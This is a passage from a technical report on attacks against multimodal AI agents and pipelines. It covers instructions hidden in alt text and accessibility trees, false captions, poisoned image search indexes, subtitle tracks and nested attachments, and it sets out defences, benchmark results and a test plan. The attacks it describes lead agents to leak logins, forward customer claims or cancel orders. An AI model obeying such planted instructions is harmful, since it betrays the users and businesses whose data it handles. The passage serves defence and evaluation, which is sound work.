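and reports no damage. It has no pixels to contradict the label. If the photograph had no alt text, the line would contain only the word "image" and an empty name, like one in a tree printed in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The agent should then say that it can't tell.

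An agent that uses only a screenshot receives the pixels but not the alt text. It can report the hole if the photograph is large enough on the screen. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests models with both kinds of software, one in which the model names an element from the tree and one in which it gives screen coordinates. The same model could therefore give opposite answers about the roof, depending on which software it uses.

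An agent that receives both could notice the contradiction, but tests on Android phones suggest that it won't do so reliably. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an app that showed ordinary text on screen. Its accessibility tree contained an instruction, not shown on screen, for the agent to open the phone's settings and report the build number. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

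| Agent software | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Mobile-Use | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Half of the MobileRun trials also gave the model screenshots. Gemma followed the instruction in all ten of those trials and in nine of the ten without screenshots. Qwen followed it in six trials with screenshots and seven without. Counting only completed attacks understates how often the instruction had an effect. In Mobile-Use, Qwen started to carry it out in four of the five trials. These are small samples from two open models, and settings left over from one trial may have made the next attack easier.

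An attacker with a copy of the model can compute attack text that works on many web pages. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, did this against an agent based on Llama 3.1 and made it reveal login details or click advertisements on real websites.

Alt text can also reach a model through a search index, without a browser agent. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, put instructions in web pages, and older open models then used those pages to answer questions. The attack success rate was 27.8% for alt text and 9.6% for ARIA labels, which describe page elements to screen readers. The prompt told the models not to follow instructions in the pages.

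### False captions without instructions

A caption can mislead a model just by being wrong. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions about images and video, and changed only the accompanying text. The most harmful text was relevant to the question, contradicted the picture and supported one wrong answer without stating it. For a question about what broke a roof tile, such a caption might describe a hailstorm when the picture shows a fallen branch.

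This kind of text reduced accuracy by up to 53.1%. Text that was irrelevant, or that contradicted the picture without favouring an answer, usually reduced it less. Larger models were more accurate with good captions but no more reliable with misleading ones, and some lost more accuracy than their smaller versions.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested how false captions affected models' answers to questions about counting and position. Four commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than five open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. The commercial models still made mistakes when reconciling the caption with the picture. One, for example, identified a cooler as the "bucket" mentioned in the caption. All four now have successors.

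Persuasion in conversation can have a similar effect. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* that the performance of 11 models fell by an average of more than 48.2% after one round of false but persuasive text. Captions are usually shorter and don't argue with the model, so this figure may overstate the danger they pose.

Images can mislead more than captions do. *VisualMontage* (2026) arranged authentic images into social-media feeds that suggested something false. The attack success rate was 41.6% with the captions alone, 72.1% with the images alone and 63.7% with both, so removing the captions from those feeds would have made the attack more effective.

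### Poisoned search indexes

False captions can do more damage in a search index, because they also affect which pictures the model receives. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, studied systems that rank each picture by a score of the form

score = α × s_image + (1 − α) × s_caption

Here s_image and s_caption measure how closely the picture and its caption match the question, and α sets the weight of the picture. Suppose α is 0.5 and the clerk searches for damage at a particular address. The right photograph has an s_image of 0.3 and an s_caption of 0.6, for a score of 0.45. A photograph of another roof has an s_image of 0.2, but an attacker has given it a caption that scores 0.8. Its total is 0.50, so it ranks first, and its false caption goes to the model as evidence.

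The attacker in the study changed only captions and had no access to the search or answering models. The attacker had a language model write several candidates, discarded those that didn't match the picture well enough, and chose the remaining one closest to the expected question. The researchers added one false caption per question.

The highest attack success rate was 91.6%, but it came from a search model that had found the right picture for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. Two search models that had found it more than 96% of the time before the attack had rates between 40% and 53%. Even these rates may be too high, because Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the false caption, even if the model had never received that caption. In one test, the system retrieved the false caption for 40.4% of questions, yet the reported success rate was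 50.0%. The two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, are also old.

Removing captions from the search would make it less accurate when there is no attack. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which a second model chose the best of five retrieved pictures. Without an attack, it kept the right picture 66.4% of the time when given only the pictures and 81.6% when also given the captions. After the attacker added a false picture and caption for each question, captions slightly lowered the rate, from 40.8% to 37.6%. In another attack, the researchers used a caption that claimed to be relevant to every question, to make the second model more likely to keep the picture.

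Machine-written captions are also vulnerable, because an attacker can edit the picture that the captioning model describes. *Vis-Poison* (2026) made small, local edits to pictures in an index of 30,000. With machine-written captions, the attack success rate, measured on the final answer, was above 40% for all six answering models.

### Subtitles and video descriptions

A video file can contain several subtitle tracks, and subtitles can also come in a separate file. Each entry has a start time, an end time and some text, which a player shows between those times if the viewer has switched the track on. Software that produces a transcript may instead delete the times and join all the text, which is faster and takes less computation than recognising the speech.

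A model that reads a supplied transcript can receive words that no viewer has seen. If a caption entry starts at 11:00 in the surveyor's ten-minute video, players never show it, but it is still in the transcript. WebVTT, the usual subtitle format on the web, also permits comments that players don't display. The pipeline may also choose a different language track from the one the clerk watches.

Supplied subtitles can also be false. If a surveyor says in a video that a chimney is unsafe but the subtitles read "safe", a pipeline that uses the subtitles instead of the audio never processes what the surveyor said. An online video's title and description can be false too. A model that receives 32 frames and a long description gets far more detail from the text than from the frames, and may repeat a claim from the description as if the video had shown it.

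There seem to be no published success rates for attacks through subtitle files or video descriptions. The caption studies make such attacks plausible, but most of their tests used still images.

### Attachments start the pipeline again

PDFs, emails, office documents and archives can contain complete files. A pipeline that opens an attachment repeats every step it took for the original upload, so an attacker can target any of those steps again through the attachment.

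Files embedded in other files may get weaker checks. An upload form can limit size and type, but it doesn't separately check a file inside a PDF. An email scanner may check only the attached archive, while a later indexing program opens the spreadsheets inside it. The user may not know the inner file exists, because a PDF viewer lists embedded files in a side panel and their contents don't appear in the page images or the text layer.

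Even a visible attachment can contain an attack alongside genuine material. In *The AI Is the Phisher*, the security company Radware put instructions in documents and shared them with, or sent them to, a user of Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. The documents could also contain real business information. The assistant then presented the attacker's message as part of its own answer, where a user is less likely to suspect it than in an email from a stranger.

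Nested files also multiply quickly. If an archive contains ten archives, each of those contains ten more, and so on for five levels, the pipeline has to open 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 files. Stopping after two levels reduces that to 110.

A depth limit needs a clear definition of a level. Word documents are ZIP archives, so one program might count a picture in an emailed Word document as two levels down and another as three. If the scanner stops at level two and the extractor at level three, the model can receive a file that the scanner never checked. Both should use the same depth limit and also limit the number of files, total bytes and processing time for the whole upload. When the pipeline reaches a limit, it should tell the user which files it left out. Otherwise an attacker can keep an inconvenient document from the model by nesting it too deeply.

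Processing each attachment separately limits the damage from malicious ones that go undetected. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes giving each file to its own copy of the model and restricting what that copy can return, for example to an amount or a category. A malicious invoice could still cause its copy to return a false amount, but it couldn't change how the system treats the other files. This works only if the task can be divided, so it doesn't suit a task like checking whether an email contradicts its attachment, where the model needs both together.

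### Defences

The simplest protection is an allow-list of metadata fields. An insurer may need a photograph's date and location but not its description or the name of the editing software. The pipeline can convert the date to a standard form and the location to two numbers, so neither can carry an instruction, although either can still be false. Titles, captions and alt text are harder to restrict this way because they need free text to be useful.

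*Prismata* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages by listing the elements an agent may use. Its evaluation treats an overly strict list as a loss of usefulness, not of security. That is right for prompt injection, but a missing element can also make an answer wrong. If the list leaves out a note that a price excludes tax, the clerk gets the wrong total.

General-purpose cleaning tools protect some fields better than others. In Guo and Wei's tests, a common HTML sanitiser reduced the success rate of attacks through alt text from 27.8% to 11.1%, but the rate for ARIA labels only from 9.6% to 9.3%. Adding a filter for invisible characters and requiring a citation for every sentence brought both rates to about 5%. Together, the sanitiser and character filter reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

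Source labels show the model where text came from, such as "description written by the page's author". The pipeline has to add them early because converting a PDF to plain text discards the annotations and structure that could identify the source, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out. Labels can also reduce accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues added a remark that the caption might be wrong, models recovered some accuracy if the caption was false but became less accurate if it was correct.

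Models also depend on the markers that separate a picture from its caption. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 12B. When researchers interfered with the markers and asked what the image showed, the model repeated words from the caption. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* uses a stronger method, which replaces untrusted text with variables so that the model planning the next action doesn't read it.

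Consistency checks compare the text with the picture or sound. Measuring the similarity between an image and its caption did not work against Edemacu and Shokri's attack, because the attacker had chosen captions that would pass. Similarity scores may also be nearly the same for "damaged roof" and "undamaged roof". Rewording the user's question changed the attack's success rates by less than five percentage points.

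Murray's PhantomLint tool can compare a web page's text with its appearance, but it examines only text nodes, the parts of HTML that normally appear as words on the page. Alt text is an attribute of an image, so the tool would probably skip it. A pipeline could instead ask a vision model the user's question twice, once with the caption and once without, and report any difference between the answers. This doubles the number of model calls for each picture, and none of these studies tested it.

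The pipeline can check subtitles by transcribing the audio and comparing the two texts. Speech recognition errors would produce dozens of differences in a ten-minute commentary, even if the subtitles were perfect. A threshold on the total number of differences would catch an entirely false transcript but not the removal of a single "not". The software should therefore check differences in amounts and negations separately. It should also flag any subtitles timed after the end of the video.

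Developers can also make the model itself more resistant. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of correct and false captions, and its accuracy with false captions came close to its normal level. Le and colleagues adjusted models' internal calculations while the models were answering. This raised accuracy by an average of seven percentage points with the most harmful text, but lowered it by 1.3 points with accurate text.

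Deleting all descriptive text would prevent many of these attacks, but it would also remove information some people depend on. For a blind person who uses a screen reader, alt text is part of the human view. An assistant that drops it creates a view mismatch, and the user can no longer compare the assistant's answer with the description they heard. Subtitles have the same role for a deaf viewer. An agent can also learn from labels what an unmarked icon does, which a screenshot may not make clear.

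Vision models can't yet replace these descriptions for everyone. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) describes an interface made for a blind user in Nepal, where internet access is intermittent and commercial screen readers are expensive. A service that must upload a screenshot for every page would work poorly for that user. It is better to leave alt text and subtitles in place for people and give the model a labelled copy. If an image doesn't match its alt text, the assistant should report both the alt text and what the image appears to show, so that a user who can't see the image knows the description may be wrong.

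## Defences that cover the whole pipeline

Fixing one channel does not protect the others. An assistant that ignores hidden text in PDFs may still obey an instruction that appears when the software shrinks a photograph. An insurer therefore also needs measures that apply to every input.

### The canonical copy

A pipeline can make a canonical copy, the one version that the checker, the user and the model all receive, in this order:

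1. Fetch the file once and store its bytes with a hash.
2. Decide the file type once, then decode the file in an isolated process with limits on size, memory and time.
3. Send every attached file back to step 1.
4. Draw document pages, rotate photographs as their tags specify, and composite transparent images on a declared background.
5. Resize pictures, mix and resample sound, and choose video frames.
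6. Extract any text the model needs from the result of step 5, not from the original file.
7. Check the content, then give the same copy to the user and the model.

Limits that protect the decoder must apply before it runs. Content checks belong at the end of the pipeline, because any earlier check examines something the model never receives. Suppose every pixel in a PNG is black, but only those that form the letters of an instruction are opaque, and the rest are transparent. A checker that drops the alpha channel gets a solid black rectangle and finds no text. The pipeline then composites the image on white, and the model receives black words on a white background.

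The same mistake is possible at other steps:

| Check runs before | What it examines | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| The last download | The page at the time of approval | A later version of the page |
| Resizing | Letters too faint to read | The same letters in solid black |
| Downmixing | The left and right audio channels | A voice from the low-frequency channel |
| Frame selection | Its own sample of frames | Different frames |

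The arrangement fails if any program can still reach the original file. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a similar gateway for images, sound and video, whose protection depends on every request passing through it. The design has no test results, but the vLLM model family with its own fetching code shows why that condition matters. Tools can also introduce unchecked input, for example when a model runs Python code on the original spreadsheet and reads the output.

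An application that uses another company's model controls only the steps before it sends the request. The provider may resize a picture again or extract a PDF's text layer. The application can reduce this risk by sending PDF pages as images, at a size the provider doesn't need to change.

Viewers and loudspeakers differ, so no single copy matches what everyone sees or hears. The pipeline can only use one version and show the user which one.

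Normalising also discards information, through re-encoding as well as resizing. Re-encoding a signed PDF breaks its digital signature, which covers the original bytes. The pipeline should therefore verify signatures before re-encoding and keep the original where the model's tools can't open it. If the clerk later asks about one tile, the software can crop that area from the original at full size and put the crop through the same steps.

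A visible instruction survives all seven steps. The clerk can find it by looking at the canonical copy, but nobody looks at that copy when an agent processes files overnight.

### Comparing two views

A pipeline can also extract the same content by two routes and compare the results. Liu and Ming suggest this for PDFs, under the name dual-view consistency, as a longer-term defence. If V is the set of claims in the human view and X the set in the model view, their two integrity conditions give two lists to check:

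additions = X \ V and omissions = V \ X

The first list contains claims that appear only in the model view, and the second contains claims that appear only in the human view. If a repair cost has been altered, the wrong figure appears in the first list as an addition and the right figure appears in the second as an omission.

An exact comparison of text reports every difference in hyphens and line breaks. Comparing only which words appear misses changes in their order. A comparison that keeps the order would notice the font that turns ABC into CAB, although Liu and Ming write that no check based on differences would. Order matters if, for example, the page prices the gutter at 400 and the chimney at 900, and the extracted text swaps the prices. Both versions contain the same two amounts, so the software has to check that each repair has the same price in both.

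Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 has a planted difference, and the comparison catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 documents, it finds 95 attacks and raises 1,998 false alarms, so about one alarm in 22 is real. Checking every alarm takes about 105 hours at three minutes each. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés, and at that higher rate about a third of the alarms would be real.

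An operator can reduce the work by comparing only what the next action depends on. Before a payment, that means the amount, the account number and the payee. The operator can also run Liu and Ming's structural scanner first. If it sends 7% of papers for the full comparison, the average time per paper falls from 20 seconds to 0.3 + 0.07 × 20 = 1.7 seconds, but the full comparison then never examines an attack that the scanner misses.

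Two routes can agree and both be wrong if they share a faulty or lossy step. Two OCR programs that receive a picture from the same faulty loader will both read it sideways, and two speech recognisers will both miss a word that the downmix has cancelled. The routes should therefore separate as early as possible, ideally with different decoders. Even then, agreement shows only that both found the same content, so comparing them won't catch a false price printed plainly on the page.

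If a language model compares the views, instructions in the document could target that model too, so ordinary code is safer for comparing amounts and dates. When the views differ, the pipeline shouldn't silently pick one, because the attacker may control either. It can hold the payment and show the clerk both.

### Source labels and restrictions on tool calls

A source label records where content came from, such as the clerk, the company's address book or an outside email. If the label is only written into the prompt, the model may not follow it, and tests of such warnings have given mixed results. Software outside the model can instead store the label with the data and enforce rules based on it.

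Labels have to survive processing. If a program computes a value from several inputs, the value should carry all their labels:

L(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

When OCR reads a date from a photograph attached to the surveyor's email, the date therefore keeps the label "surveyor's email", and so does a summary that mentions it. Without this rule, an attacker could remove a label just by having the model rephrase the text.

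Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the surveyor's latest email, add the inspection to the calendar and tell the roofer when it is. The email proposes Tuesday at ten. It also contains an instruction in white type for the assistant to forward the month's claims to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the email and chooses the next tool call, so it may follow the planted instruction instead of the clerk's request. The Trail of Bits demonstration exploited the same arrangement, using an instruction in a shrunken image to make the agent send out calendar data.

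A safer design divides the work. A planning model receives the clerk's request but not the email, and writes the whole plan in advance:

1. Search the mailbox for the latest message from the surveyor.
2. Have a reading model extract one date and time from it.
3. Create a calendar entry at that time.
4. Look up the roofer in the clerk's address book and send a fixed sentence containing that time.

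The reading model has no tools, and the software accepts only a valid date and time from it. Even if the model follows the planted line, it can't forward anything, because the plan contains no such step. The surveyor, or someone posing as the surveyor, can still give a false date, but that would send the roofer on the wrong day, not leak customers' claims.

The labels matter when the plan has to be less restrictive. If the clerk says "send the time to the contractor named in the email", the recipient's address is labelled "surveyor's email". A rule can require the clerk's approval before anything is sent to an address with that label. The approval window has to come from the software and show the real address and message, because a model under an attacker's control can describe its actions falsely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which attackers had to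 carry out an injection and also hide it from the user.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called CaMeL. It turns the request into a short program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% that an unprotected system completed. The guarantees cover only what the policies forbid, so they don't ensure that a summary is accurate or block an action that the policy's writer forgot to forbid.

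Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. "Do whatever the surveyor asks for in this email" makes the email the source of the instructions, so the software must refuse, ask for approval at each step or accept the risk. Frequent approval prompts become less effective, because people who approve fifty harmless actions a day stop reading the prompts.

Simple limits also help when nobody has redesigned the agent. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's automated tester on an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. The attacker cut one item to the minimum price of $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The minimum price limited the loss on each sale. Tying each item's price to its cost and letting customers cancel only their own orders would probably have stopped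 all three actions, regardless of the model's output.

### How well models resist in late 2026

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions, but they still differ widely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker in early December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download the Nvidia and Moonshot models, so a company that runs one on its own servers to protect its customers' files may give up most of this resistance.

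These totals don't separate images from text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, breaks results down by type of use. It uses an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time overall. The rate was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest overall rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

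The card's prompt-injection results include no separate rates for photographs or PDFs that a user uploads. The figure for graphical interfaces is the closest to a rate for images, since agents that use these interfaces usually work from screenshots. The earlier comparison by Liu, Xu and colleagues separates document text from page images, but it covers smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that refine their attacks, and the table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards inspect incoming material for injections, and in the browsing test they also block suspicious tool calls.

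| Setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and in the graphical interface, and ten in browsing. The browsing attacks reached the model through screenshots or page text, but they were less adaptive than the others because the testers had developed them against an older model. Attackers had no successes in 110 scenarios, but they may still be able to break up to about 3% of similar ones.

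The coding figures are high partly because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests. A classifier sends it any request that it flags as a possible cybersecurity risk. Under the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Customers' requests are rerouted in the same way, so the higher figures describe the product they use. The choice of which model reads a file is therefore part of the pipeline's configuration, and one safety measure, such as this classifier, can weaken another by changing the model.

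Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### What adaptive attackers change

A low attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks can rise sharply when the attacker improves. Opus 5 is the clearest case. Without safeguards, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained an attacker for longer on more varied attacks, and the rate against the same model was 90.93%. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the scenarios used in the test. That is a fair objection to the absolute number, but it doesn't make the 2.68% more reliable, since the earlier attacker had the same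 advantage and less training.

The standard benchmark shows a milder version of this. In July, the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, the figure Schneier on Security quoted. By September it had risen to 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the set-up, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns alongside them. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, attackers succeeded against it 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The tests differ, since direct injections come from the user's side of the conversation and Gray Swan's come from material the agent reads. Even so, a model's resistance to one attacker is evidently a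 poor predictor of its resistance to another.

Published defences have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A paper that tests a defence only against attacks that predate it is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and this applies to many of the image, sound and document detectors too.

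### Training or permissions

Some developers expect models to learn to ignore hostile content, and the trend supports this. In February 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards 78.6% of the time, or in 11 of 14 scenarios. The September figure for Fable 5.1 was two of 14, though the attacker may have changed in between. OpenAI found that its training against GPT-Red left ability and unnecessary refusals unchanged, so this resistance doesn't seem to reduce usefulness the way a restricted plan does. A trained model can also handle open-ended requests that no fixed plan allows.

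The opposing view is that permissions must be enforced outside the model, because the model resists each attack only with some probability and the attacker chooses how often to try. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic notes in its card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

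Cisco's researchers reach the same conclusion from multi-turn conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rates rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The user carried out these attacks, so the results are more relevant to a hostile uploader than to a clerk who opens a malicious document in good faith.

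The case for rules enforced outside the model is much stronger for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts works the same way however well the attacker writes, and the measured loss of usefulness is modest. But permissions cannot stop an assistant from telling the clerk that a damaged roof is sound. The only protections against that are the model's own judgement, an accurate view of the file and a person who checks. The main disagreement is about tasks between these extremes, such as managing a whole inbox, where a useful agent needs more freedom than anyone can write rules for in advance.

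### A test plan for every channel

An operator can test a pipeline with harmless files that contain code words instead of attacks. Each channel needs one test for added content, one for distorted content and one for missing content.

| Channel | Addition | Distortion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A word that the server gives only to agents | A price that changes after the first request | A paragraph that loads late |
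| PDF | A white word on a white page | Two columns stored in the wrong order | A word inside a picture on page 120 |
| Image | A word that is legible only after shrinking | A house number with a rotation tag | A small third mark beside two large ones |
| Sound | A word in the low-frequency channel | "Fifteen" and "fifty" spoken over wind | A word inverted in one channel |
| Video | A word in a single frame | A remark about an object shown for one second | A three-second event |
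| Captions and metadata | A word in a photograph's description field | A caption that contradicts the picture | Subtitles that explain a silent scene |
| Attachments | A word in a file that the viewer doesn't open | A file whose name gives the wrong type | A document nested below the depth limit |

The tester writes down what a person sees or hears, then asks the model ordinary questions about the file. The pipeline passes an addition test if the code word never appears in an answer. It passes an omission test if the model reports the missing item or the service identifies the part it left out. It fails the omission test if the model answers confidently but ignores the item.

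Running the 21 tests ten times each through both the API and the web chat tak 420 runs. Repeating them with clean versions of the same files, to check whether the model would have given the wrong answer anyway, doubles that to 840. Ten runs are enough to find faults that occur nearly every time, but no failures in ten runs is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28%. For a channel that can trigger payments, about 300 runs without a failure are needed to lower that limit to roughly 1%.

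A second set of tests covers the model's actions. The tester plants an instruction to call a harmless logging tool and records how often the call goes through after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, first with the model alone and then with every safeguard switched on. Someone should then spend a few days rewriting the instructions that failed to trigger the call, because developers soon adapt to a fixed list, and passing it no longer shows that the defences can stop new attacks.

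The operator has to repeat both sets after any change to a decoder, a resizer, a model or the rule that decides which model answers. The operator should spend extra time on sound and video because there is little outside research on them. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, of which 58 involved images or video, but only nine involved audio and four dealt specifically with video.
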